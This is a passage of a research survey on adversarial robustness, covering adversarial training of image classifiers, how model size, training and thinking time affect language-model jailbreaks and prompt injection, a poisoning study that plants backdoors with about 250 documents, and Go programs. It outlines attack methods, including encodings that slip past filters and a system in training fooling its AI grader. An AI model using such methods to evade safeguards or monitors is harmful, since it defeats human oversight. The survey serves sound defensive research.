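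A solution after transformative AI was given a 45% probability. Once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable AI, work on robustness could attract as much money as all of information security does today, or even as much as a country's defence budget. AI could also do some of the research. Attackers would have more money and better tools too, so this outcome is most likely if there are defences that are hard to discover but extremely hard to break once found, like the best modern ciphers.

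The remaining 35% went to "never". One reason was a fixed balance between attack and defence. Another was that people can still be manipulated, even though they evolved partly to detect manipulation by others. Some cult members have lost their possessions, their freedom and even their lives. However, perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings such as noughts and crosses, where a program can avoid losing by working through every possible continuation. A more general system might learn to recognise exploitation as it happens, though learning from attackers would expose it to data poisoning.

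The three figures are subjective guesses. They imply a 65% chance of an eventual solution, and a 45/(45 + 35), or about 56%, chance of a solution after transformative AI if none is found before it.

One reader objected that the essay's standard does not distinguish between "cannot be exploited" and "will not be exploited". On a loose reading, people could meet it by making sure that nobody tries to cause a catastrophe, and an AI that had taken over the world would pass because nobody could exploit it any more. The reader thought that, for some people, the importance of the whole research field depends almost entirely on this distinction. If laws and a lack of motive are enough to protect a system, its model can stay brittle. Another reader warned that relying on such protection is dangerous because owners tend to leave a weakness unrepaired when exploiting it isn't worth anyone's time, so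 it will still be there if the stakes rise or attacks suddenly become easier.

Gleave has since become more optimistic. In March 2024, the introduction to *Exploitable by Default*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, still described capabilities as improving much faster than robustness. By the summer of 2026, he was saying that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage, but that defenders now seemed to have it in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful projects. An attack on an image classifier only has to flip one label, whereas a jailbreak has to keep a model complying for thousands of tokens without the model or a separate monitor detecting it. The jailbreaker may also have to get past account bans.

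He qualified this by noting that a determined expert can still break the best models within weeks, and that a government could afford to do so. Many requests also have both good and bad uses, especially in cybersecurity, and a model that refuses them all leaves defenders without help. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) still described current safeguards as "not robust", but noted that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. These statements are consistent, because a company that fixes weaknesses quickly enough can stay ahead of most attackers without having a robust model.

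### Where the views part

It should be possible to measure whether capability improves robustness when nobody works on defence. The 2023 essay suggested plotting both against model size to see whether the gap between them widens or closes. FAR.AI's own *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found clear gains in robustness from size in models that had undergone adversarial training, but little in models fine-tuned only on ordinary data. If this holds generally, capability mainly increases what a given amount of defensive work can achieve.

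Defence may gain on some kinds of attack but not others. Gleave's argument for optimism relies on the attacker needing the model's help for a long time. It doesn't apply to prompt injection, where an agent can send away someone's files after misreading a single sentence.

The views also differ on whether some brittleness is unavoidable in principle. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against adversarial attack. The University of Edinburgh article, citing many experiments and some emerging mathematical theory, calls this an "impossibly high bar" if "resilient" is taken literally. A proof that every classifier must have some failures would not refute Schneier unless it also showed that those failures stay easy to find, because his view requires only that attacks on the model become harder than attacks on the software around it.

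These disputes matter less to people who think a safe system can contain a brittle model. Cummings would put a person in charge of the system, and FAR.AI's essay favours designs that limit the damage when an attack on one component succeeds. The essay's main concern was AI systems that grade other AI systems during training, since the system in training gains by fooling its grader. A reader replied that the grader doesn't have to withstand every attack if people keep correcting it as the other system changes. Gleave doubted that people could correct it fast enough.

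## How much did a decade of work on image classifiers achieve?

Research on image classifiers is the longest-running test of whether time and effort reduce brittleness, because the central problem has stayed the same since 2017. The usual test still uses small CIFAR-10 images and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 brightness steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which lets readers compare results from different years.

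### Training against the worst case

Nearly all of the best classifiers use adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, which is one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network f. The inner step holds the network fixed and searches for the permitted version x′ of each training image that gives the highest loss. The outer step adjusts θ to lower the loss on those altered images. Because this changes the network, the old attacks may no longer be the worst ones, so the inner search starts again with each batch until training ends.

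Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner step. To see how much it might miss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches around each image ended at many different altered versions, but these had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would also resist any other attack that relies on gradients.

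"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. The paper called the robustness "still far from satisfactory", but its network for handwritten digits reached 89% under attack, and it suggested that secure networks were within reach. It also invited other researchers to attack the networks. AutoAttack, released three years later, lowered the CIFAR-10 result only to about 44%, an unusually small drop for this field.

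The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Every PGD step runs the image forward through the network and then backward to get the gradient, which is most of the computation in an ordinary training step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation. The network also has to be bigger, because it needs a more complicated boundary to keep a margin around every image. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every image, although they could learn the task well with ordinary training.

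Adversarial training takes less computation if each attack is a single large step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used this method on ImageNet to train classifiers that resisted single-step attacks. Some did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, because the simple attack left a regular pattern that revealed the correct label. But networks trained this way often have no resistance to PGD. *SORA* (2026) reports two tests in which plain one-step training produced robust accuracies of 0.42% and 0%.

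Researchers are still trying to make fast adversarial training reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. An added check prevented this in all four runs that used it, and the resulting small networks scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method that takes several times as much computation did better in the comparison.

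### The record since 2017

| Year | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44% | Multi-step adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.9% | Larger network, parameters averaged over training |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 50 million synthetic images, revised network design |
| 2024 | 73.7% | Hundreds of millions of synthetic images |
| 2024 | 75.3% | A filter on internal values, added after training |

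According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the last figure was still the best on the leaderboard in July 2026, and the newest entry of any kind dated from 2024. The record-holder gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, so an attacker can still fool it on about a fifth of those. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right.

Scores are lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the leaderboard's best robust accuracy is 44.78%. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps, it is 62.12%. The leaderboard understates what researchers have achieved on ImageNet, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0%, with 83.9% on unaltered images.

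In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different combinations of these changes to find out which had helped most. The most important were synthetic images, network size and the choice of loss. One successful loss also penalises any difference between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked copy. The choice of loss mattered most when there were no synthetic images, and size mattered more when there were.

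The synthetic images come from generative models, which produce new pictures that resemble the originals. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and a large network needs far more than that to become robust. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that their larger network was no more robust on ImageNet than a smaller one until they gave both a bigger training set.

The final gain, from 73.71% to 75.28%, required no further training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took the previous record-holder and changed how it handles its internal values. If a value a lies close to its average μ, the network replaces it with the average:

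a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise stays the same

where σ is the value's standard deviation and α sets the width of the band. The idea is that small variations around the average tell the network little about the object but give an attacker something to exploit. However, inside the band the filter has a gradient of zero, so it could cause gradient masking. AutoAttack's gradient-free search offers some protection, but the last 1.6 points are still less certain than the rest of the record.

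Some of the other gains are hard to reproduce. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt one published method, checked their code and settings carefully, and got 59.92%, while the original paper reported 63.58%. They suspect such methods depend on small details of the training set-up.

### How far more computing would go

Debenedetti and colleagues also fitted a curve to their best results at each level of computing:

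robust accuracy = C × (computing)^0.01

With an exponent this small, ten times as much computing multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Ordinary accuracy grows much faster with computing. The researchers concluded that developers could not solve the problem by spending more on the same methods.

The curve describes their own training runs, though, which used at most a million synthetic images and never exceeded 60.14%, when the leaderboard was already at 71%. Wang and colleagues gained more robustness from added computing on ImageNet. They used about fifty times as much computing, a larger network, and more than a billion images instead of about a million, and robust accuracy under PGD rose from 53.0% to 68.2%. Attributing all of that gain to computing gives an exponent of about 0.06. They saw no sign of a plateau. Their method reduced computing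 by training mostly on shrunken images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a stronger one. Even so, the largest model needed about 15 times as much computing as the previous record-holder.

Bartoldson and colleagues made a more detailed forecast for CIFAR-10. They varied the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the quality of the synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack to

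L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting near that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors then available.

The same curves showed that earlier researchers had used their computing power inefficiently, training networks that were too large on too few images. With the same amount of training computation as the previous record-holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size and scored about one point higher. They then set the 73.71% record by using more computation. The forecast is therefore best read as a limit on one family of networks and one style of training. A new method could change the curve, and the filter of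 Amini and colleagues has since added 1.6 points with almost no drawback.

### Pictures that people get wrong too

If attacks never change the right answer, a perfect classifier should score 100%, so a ceiling of 90% is odd. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of the attacks had changed what the pictures showed. To check, they took the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best model had failed on and showed them to three members of the research team and to GPT-4.

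Participants labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. Each did at least 21% worse on these than on the unaltered versions, so the blurriness of CIFAR-10 cannot explain all of the errors. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model. For example, an attacked picture of a horse may now look like some other animal, and the benchmark counts it as an error when the classifier labels it as that animal.

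This weakens the claim that progress has stalled, since more than a quarter of the model's remaining errors were on invalid images. Without those images, its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. A classifier could therefore get every valid image right and still score only about 93% on the usual benchmark. The problem probably gets worse as classifiers improve. Earlier research found that people are more easily fooled by images designed to fool a robust network, presumably because it relies on more of the features people use.

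But removing the invalid images did not narrow the gap between the model and people. Assuming people would have got all the other images right, they averaged 90.46% on the full set, 16.8 points above the model. On the valid images alone, they averaged 96.46%, 17.0 points above the model. The model still failed on one valid image in five, while people failed on about one in 28.

The comparison is rough because it used only three researchers, who knew what the study was about. It also favours people, because the attack was designed to fool the network and nobody searched for the changes most likely to fool the researchers. The agreement between the human score and the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but it could be partly a coincidence because the curve extends so far beyond the data.

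### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually leave out how well an ordinary classifier would do on the same task. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 leaderboard entries. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. (About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.)

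The gap between robust and ordinary classifiers in accuracy on unaltered images has been shrinking. In 2019, the average robust ImageNet classifier on the leaderboard got 62.6% of unaltered images right, 25 points below the best ordinary classifier of the time. By 2024 the average was 77.4% and the gap was under 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the record-holder of 2024 is better than the network of 2017 on both attacked and unaltered images, so researchers did not simply trade one kind of accuracy for the other. A later section covers theorems on whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

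The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier still makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%). A company that rarely faces attackers would lose more from those extra mistakes than it would gain from the added robustness, which may be one reason companies leave products brittle even when a better defence exists.

### Changes that nobody trained for

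Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues resisted changes up to the size it had trained on, but slightly larger ones sharply reduced its accuracy. Attackers can also use other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 classifiers against several kinds and found an average gap of 23.5 points between the usual result and the worst one.

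Larger-scale training also helps against kinds of attack the model wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained their biggest model only against small changes to every colour value, and its robust accuracy against those attacks was 71.0%. They then tested it with a limit on the sum of all the changes instead, which lets an attacker make big changes in a few places. The limit was enough to turn 75 of an image's colour values from fully dark to fully bright. Robust accuracy fell to 46.7%, but the best earlier model trained in the same way had reached only 33.8%. Network design also matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small design changes, especially to the layers that first process the image, significantly affected robustness.

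So robustness partly extends to some other attacks. But all of these tests involve adding up small numerical differences between two images, so they provide little evidence about robustness to stickers, rotations or unusual camera angles.

### Proofs for larger images

Certified robustness has also improved with help from generative models. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, but ordinary classifiers are bad at classifying noisy images. Researchers now often put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier to clean up each copy. The robustness proof still holds for the two models combined.

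Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model used to remove noise misestimates it, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. They improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by training the classifier on the most damaging of these errors, which is a form of adversarial training.

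Most methods also use the same amount of noise for every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) instead chooses a noise level for each image and certifies that choice too. It improved results on ImageNet by 8.6% to 17.1% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, depending on the size of the change to the image. Each answer takes about 60% more computing than with standard smoothing.

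These methods still lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) started with a classifier that gets 88.6% of ImageNet pictures right. The certified version got 70%, 60% and 48% right in three settings.

### What research time bought

The CIFAR-10 record is evidence against the view that attackers always gain as much as defenders. Between 2017 and 2024 the error rate under attack fell from 56% to 25%, while better attacks added less than two points to the error rate originally reported in 2017. But the benchmark favours the defender in one respect, because it permanently limits the attacker to changes of 8 brightness steps. An attacker can improve only by searching better within that limit, and PGD was already good at this. Attackers outside the laboratory can switch to another kind of change.

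Progress was also slow by the standards of the rest of machine learning. The ordinary version of the 2017 network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered images, and by 2020 the best ordinary classifier misclassified 0.5%, about a tenth as many. Seven years of work on robustness cut errors under attack by a little more than half.

Much of that gain came from resources that other parts of the field had produced, such as better image generators, larger networks and cheaper computing. The basic algorithm is still the one from 2017. This fits the view that robustness requires investing more resources, though researchers also had to learn how to use them, as the oversized networks show.

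If robust accuracy had kept rising at its average rate of about 4.5 points a year, the top score on the leaderboard would have reached 84% by the middle of 2026, but it stayed at 75.28%. Researchers may have reached the limits of adversarial training, or many of them may have moved on to language models. Either way, the passage of two more years was not enough to make the best classifier on the leaderboard less brittle.

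## Are larger and more capable models harder to attack?

The most robust image classifiers are large, but their developers also trained them on attacked images, so their scores do not show the effect of size alone. That effect matters for language models, which developers keep making larger whether or not anyone works on robustness. Researchers have compared robustness with size and with two other measures of capability: scores on tests of ability and the amount of computation a model does before it answers.

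It isn't obvious in advance how the comparison should come out. A larger network can draw a more complicated boundary between categories, and a more capable model should be better at recognising a trick. But it is also better at following instructions, including an attacker's. At OpenAI, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that some attacks at first became more successful when a model had more time to think, perhaps because it needs a certain amount of computation to do what the attacker wants. Attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour also often work better on larger models. (A later section covers a theorem about models that learn from their prompts.)

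### Size without training against attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, extended FAR.AI's earlier work on this question. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models are weak by current standards, but they share the same training method and text, so the differences between them should come mostly from size.

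The researchers fine-tuned each model as a classifier on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks included spotting spam, telling whether a film review was favourable and checking whether two passwords matched. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text. One attack picked the tokens at random, another used the model's gradients to choose them, and a third searched for them without using the model's internals. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, which kept the model's ordinary mistakes out of the results.

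Larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam.

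Howe and colleagues also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 to see whether they would still refuse harmful requests. Here, robustness rose steadily with size. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which the chat versions had undergone and the classifiers had not.

### Training larger models to resist

They then gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

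Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, so they learned more from each attacked example. They still needed more computation in total, because the reduction in rounds was too small to offset the extra computation each round required. Large models that were more robust at the start stayed more robust than smaller ones, but training did not widen the gap.

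Size helped more when the attack differed from those used in training. The models had trained only on strings added at the end of a text. When the attacker instead inserted the string nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted a string at the beginning, so an attacker who can choose the position can still defeat even the larger models.

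### What attack and defence cost

To compare spending on the two sides, Howe and colleagues set a target success rate of 2% and measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach it as the developer does more adversarial training. Let D be the developer's computation and A the attacker's. On a graph with logarithmic axes, they summarised the results for each model with a straight line, which corresponds to

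A = c × D^s

The exponent s is the slope of the line, and c differs for each model size. If s were 1, doubling D would double A, so neither side would gain an advantage if both doubled their spending. In the experiment, s was below 1 for every model. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker could keep up with a 1,024-fold increase in the developer's spending by increasing their own only 32-fold.

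For the same amount of adversarial training, however, the larger models took more computation to attack. A developer who both enlarges the model and trains it for longer therefore moves to a higher line, so the computation needed for an attack could grow faster than the computation spent on defense, even though every line has a slope below 1. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it.

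This is a long extrapolation from one family of models and one task, spam filtering. It also assumes the attacker uses an attack the model was trained against. The slope was even worse for the developer when the attack was of a new kind.

The comparison also depends on what each side's compute covers. The gradient-based attack computes a separate string for each text, so the attacker's total compute grows with the number of texts, while the developer trains the model only once. However, the developer's figure covers only the adversarial training and excludes the compute used to pre-train a larger model.

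### Costly attacks and cheap ones

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation three existing attacks needed against Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. The table shows the computation per request, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests. The figures in brackets show the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded after ten steps.

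| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 20 (99%) | 174 (81%) | 400 (73%) |
| Rewriting by another language model | 16 (99%) | 34 (97%) | 39 (97%) |
| Ready-made templates | 8 (99%) | 13 (98%) | 23 (94%) |

The gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, and it succeeded less often. The templates needed only 2.8 times as much and still succeeded on nearly every request. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, so the largest model was not much safer in practice.

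Even the 20-fold increase overstates the effect of size on robustness. The gradient-based search runs the target model more than a hundred times at each step, and the compute per run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a bigger model. Howe and colleagues likewise found that attacks on Qwen2.5 classifiers took a similar number of steps regardless of model size.

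An attacker can avoid some of this computation by developing the attack on a small model and using it on a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues did this, going from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computation would probably not have helped.

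Differences in training had a much larger effect than these differences in size. The same researchers attacked four versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, each saved at a different stage of training. Before any fine-tuning, all three attacks succeeded on every request. After the model learned to imitate good answers, the templates succeeded on only 50% of requests. Its developers then trained it to prefer the better of two answers, and the templates' success rate rose to 67%. After a final stage that rewarded correct solutions to problems a program can check, the rate reached 90%.

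The number of parameters stayed the same, so the initial gain in robustness came from safety training, and most of the loss that followed came from the later training stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that rewarding a model only for correct solutions can make it give less weight to refusing. Developers normally release the final version, which in this case was much less robust than an earlier one.

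### Capability across different models

The UK AI Security Institute compared leading models from different developers. It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and robustness by how well the models resisted a selection of attacks from a public competition. The attacks covered several kinds of harmful request. The institute reports an R² of 0.097, which means differences in capability account for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

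These models differed in much more than capability, including how hard their developers had worked on safeguards, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of capability. The correlation would also be weak if the models were all of similar ability, whatever the underlying relationship. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that capability alone makes models robust, because a strong effect should have been visible despite the other differences. Zaremba and colleagues also cite an older comparison by Ren and others, which found that models with more pre-training computation were, if anything, less robust on jailbreak tests.

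UK AISI also describes a way in which capability can make a system easier to attack. If the main model understands a language or an encoding that its filter doesn't, an attacker can use it to communicate with the main model without the filter noticing. The main model's greater ability then helps the attacker, unless the developer improves the filter too. (A later section covers how long experts take to break the safeguards of particular models.)

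*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that larger reward models were more vulnerable in one of its tests. Reward models score answers so that a developer can train another model to produce better ones. The researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted the attack as successful if the score went up. This happened 0.46% of the time with the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.56% with the 3-billion and 2.01% with the 8-billion.

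The other attacks edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one, and their success rate showed no steady trend with model size. Random edits to letters and words succeeded against 86% of answers with the smallest model, 57% with the middle one and 84% with the largest. The middle model was also the most resistant to two more sophisticated methods of choosing the edits. With only three models, this pattern could easily be due to chance differences between them, but it does not support the idea that larger models are more robust. All three were strong reward models trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, and as far as the researchers knew, none had undergone adversarial training.

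When the researchers trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against inserted sentences, the success rate of that attack fell from 2.33% to 0.03%, a much larger change than any difference between the three model sizes. The model was still not secure in general, because random edits succeeded against 85% of answers, down from 93%.

Weak attacks can make these models, too, look more robust than they are. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model trained to resist random edits. The attack succeeded 9% of the time when it ran a modest search and 78% when it ran a longer one.

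### Unusual pictures and chosen ones

Research on images seems to give a much clearer answer. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and fitted the line

failure rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

A tenfold increase in model size lowered the failure rate by about 13 percentage points, for example from 34% at 100 million parameters to 21% at 1 billion. A tenfold increase in training images lowered it by only 3 points. Larger models tend to be trained on more images, so the two effects overlap. With them separated, size accounted for 12.5 points and data for 0.5.

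The tests, which the paper calls black-box attacks, included random changes to colour and brightness, patterns laid over the picture, standard corruptions such as those that imitate bad photographs, and artistic renderings of familiar objects. Nobody used a model's gradients or answers to find the change that would harm it most. Zimmerli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the trend holds for gradient-based attacks.

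Most of this evidence concerns distribution shift rather than adversarial brittleness. It is good evidence that larger vision models cope better with unusual pictures, which matters for uses such as driving and content filtering. But an attacker can pick the worst change for each picture. If a large model fails on 10% of pictures after any one random change, and its failures under different changes are independent, an attacker who can try 20 changes on each picture will fool it on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of them. Real failures are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 10%.

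Large models have done badly on pictures altered by optimised attacks. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool several image models at once, in the hope that the changes would also fool commercial chatbots. A 72-billion-parameter model labelled 57% of the original pictures correctly but only 13% of the altered ones. A 90-billion-parameter model fell from 63.5% to 27%. A smaller model that had undergone extensive adversarial training got 62% right on both sets, though its scores are not directly comparable with the others because it had only 30 labels to choose from instead of 1,000.

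Zimmerli and colleagues also found that training made a large difference. ResNet50, a small older network, failed badly when they covered pictures with even a faint pattern. After they trained it on such pictures, it came close to the accuracy of six people who took the same test. It also became robust to patterns of other shapes, but not to patterns in new colours.

### Thinking for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and developers can let it write more of them without changing its parameters. Zaremba and colleagues tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In some tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by an attacker, who wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker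 had planted instructions.

In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models thought for longer, even though nobody had trained them to resist the attacks. Longer thinking also improves a model's ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training often makes them worse. If longer thinking generally made attacks less successful, models would become more robust as developers had them think longer to get better answers.

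The rules in these tests were unambiguous, however. Requests for harmful help are harder to judge, and the attack success rate on them did not always fall with more thinking. Attackers often found wordings that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time, though the law may still have loopholes. They also devised an attack that makes a model think less, which may let an attacker remove the protection of longer thinking before using another attack.

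More thinking also did little to protect against altered images. According to McDonald and colleagues, the OpenAI study's attack on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time with little thinking and 39% with the most. They suggest that thinking helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. If altered pixels make the model misidentify an object, even careful reasoning will be about the wrong object.

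To test this idea, they compared three related models with no, light and extensive adversarial training. The attacker adjusted a picture step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about what object it showed. The researchers made the models do more computation by adding up to five copies of a reminder of what the picture showed. With large permitted changes, the reminders raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the extensively trained one. With smaller changes, the lightly trained model benefited more, and the number rose from 18.8 to 27.2.

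The same pattern appeared when the models reasoned in words about the 200 altered pictures. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points in the two models with adversarial training, but the gains in the 72- and 90-billion-parameter models were not statistically significant. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from longer thinking only after the researchers made its image-processing component more robust. Computation at the time of use therefore seems to multiply the benefit of earlier training, much as model size does in the experiments of Howe and colleagues.

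Longer thinking can also create new weaknesses. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the amount of thinking by cutting a model off when it reached a limit or prompting it to continue if it stopped early. When they judged only the final answers, the results resembled OpenAI's. As the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that one 32-billion-parameter model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. The models did not get noticeably better at refusing harmful requests.

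The results reversed when the researchers judged the intermediate steps instead. One 14-billion-parameter model's steps were free of the attacker's content about 90% of the time with the shortest limit, but less than 20% of the time with the longest. The risk adds up over tokens as it does over repeated attempts at a jailbreak. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something it should not, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

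How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to steal a secret succeeds as soon as it appears anywhere they can read it, but one who has planted an instruction usually needs the model to act on it, and a model may mention an instruction only to reject it. Many companies hide the intermediate steps, which should prevent most leaks of secrets. But Wu and colleagues point out that some models search the web or run programs during these steps, so an attack can have consequences before the final answer. Attackers have also found ways to get models to reveal hidden steps.

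### Poisoning larger models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of planted documents to influence small and large models, even though larger models usually train on more text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

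Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the number of documents needed stays fixed, poisoning may become easier as training sets grow, because a larger collection from the web gives an attacker more places to plant them and makes them harder to find. Poisoning would become harder if an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. It is therefore less certain that so few documents could plant more harmful behaviour in the largest models.

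## Could a known weakness of superhuman Go programs be removed?

Go programs have been beating the best professionals since 2016. Someone who expects competence to bring robustness will therefore find it harder to blame these programs' weaknesses on a lack of competence than to explain much of the earlier evidence that way. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

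KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, has long been the strongest Go program anyone can download. As Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, its neural network suggests plausible moves in a position and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the resulting positions, which finds better moves than the network would alone. KataGo uses this search to play against itself, and the network trains to predict the search's stronger play.

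In July 2026 South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026). But the terms favored Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that he began with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

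Go should favour the defender in other ways too. An attacker can only make legal moves, at most a few hundred per turn. Playing well and being hard to beat do not fundamentally conflict in Go, whereas a classifier may lose ordinary accuracy when it becomes robust. KataGo also trained entirely against an opponent, and in theory an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit. It looks ahead before it moves, so it has a chance to catch its own mistakes.

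### An opponent trained for one target

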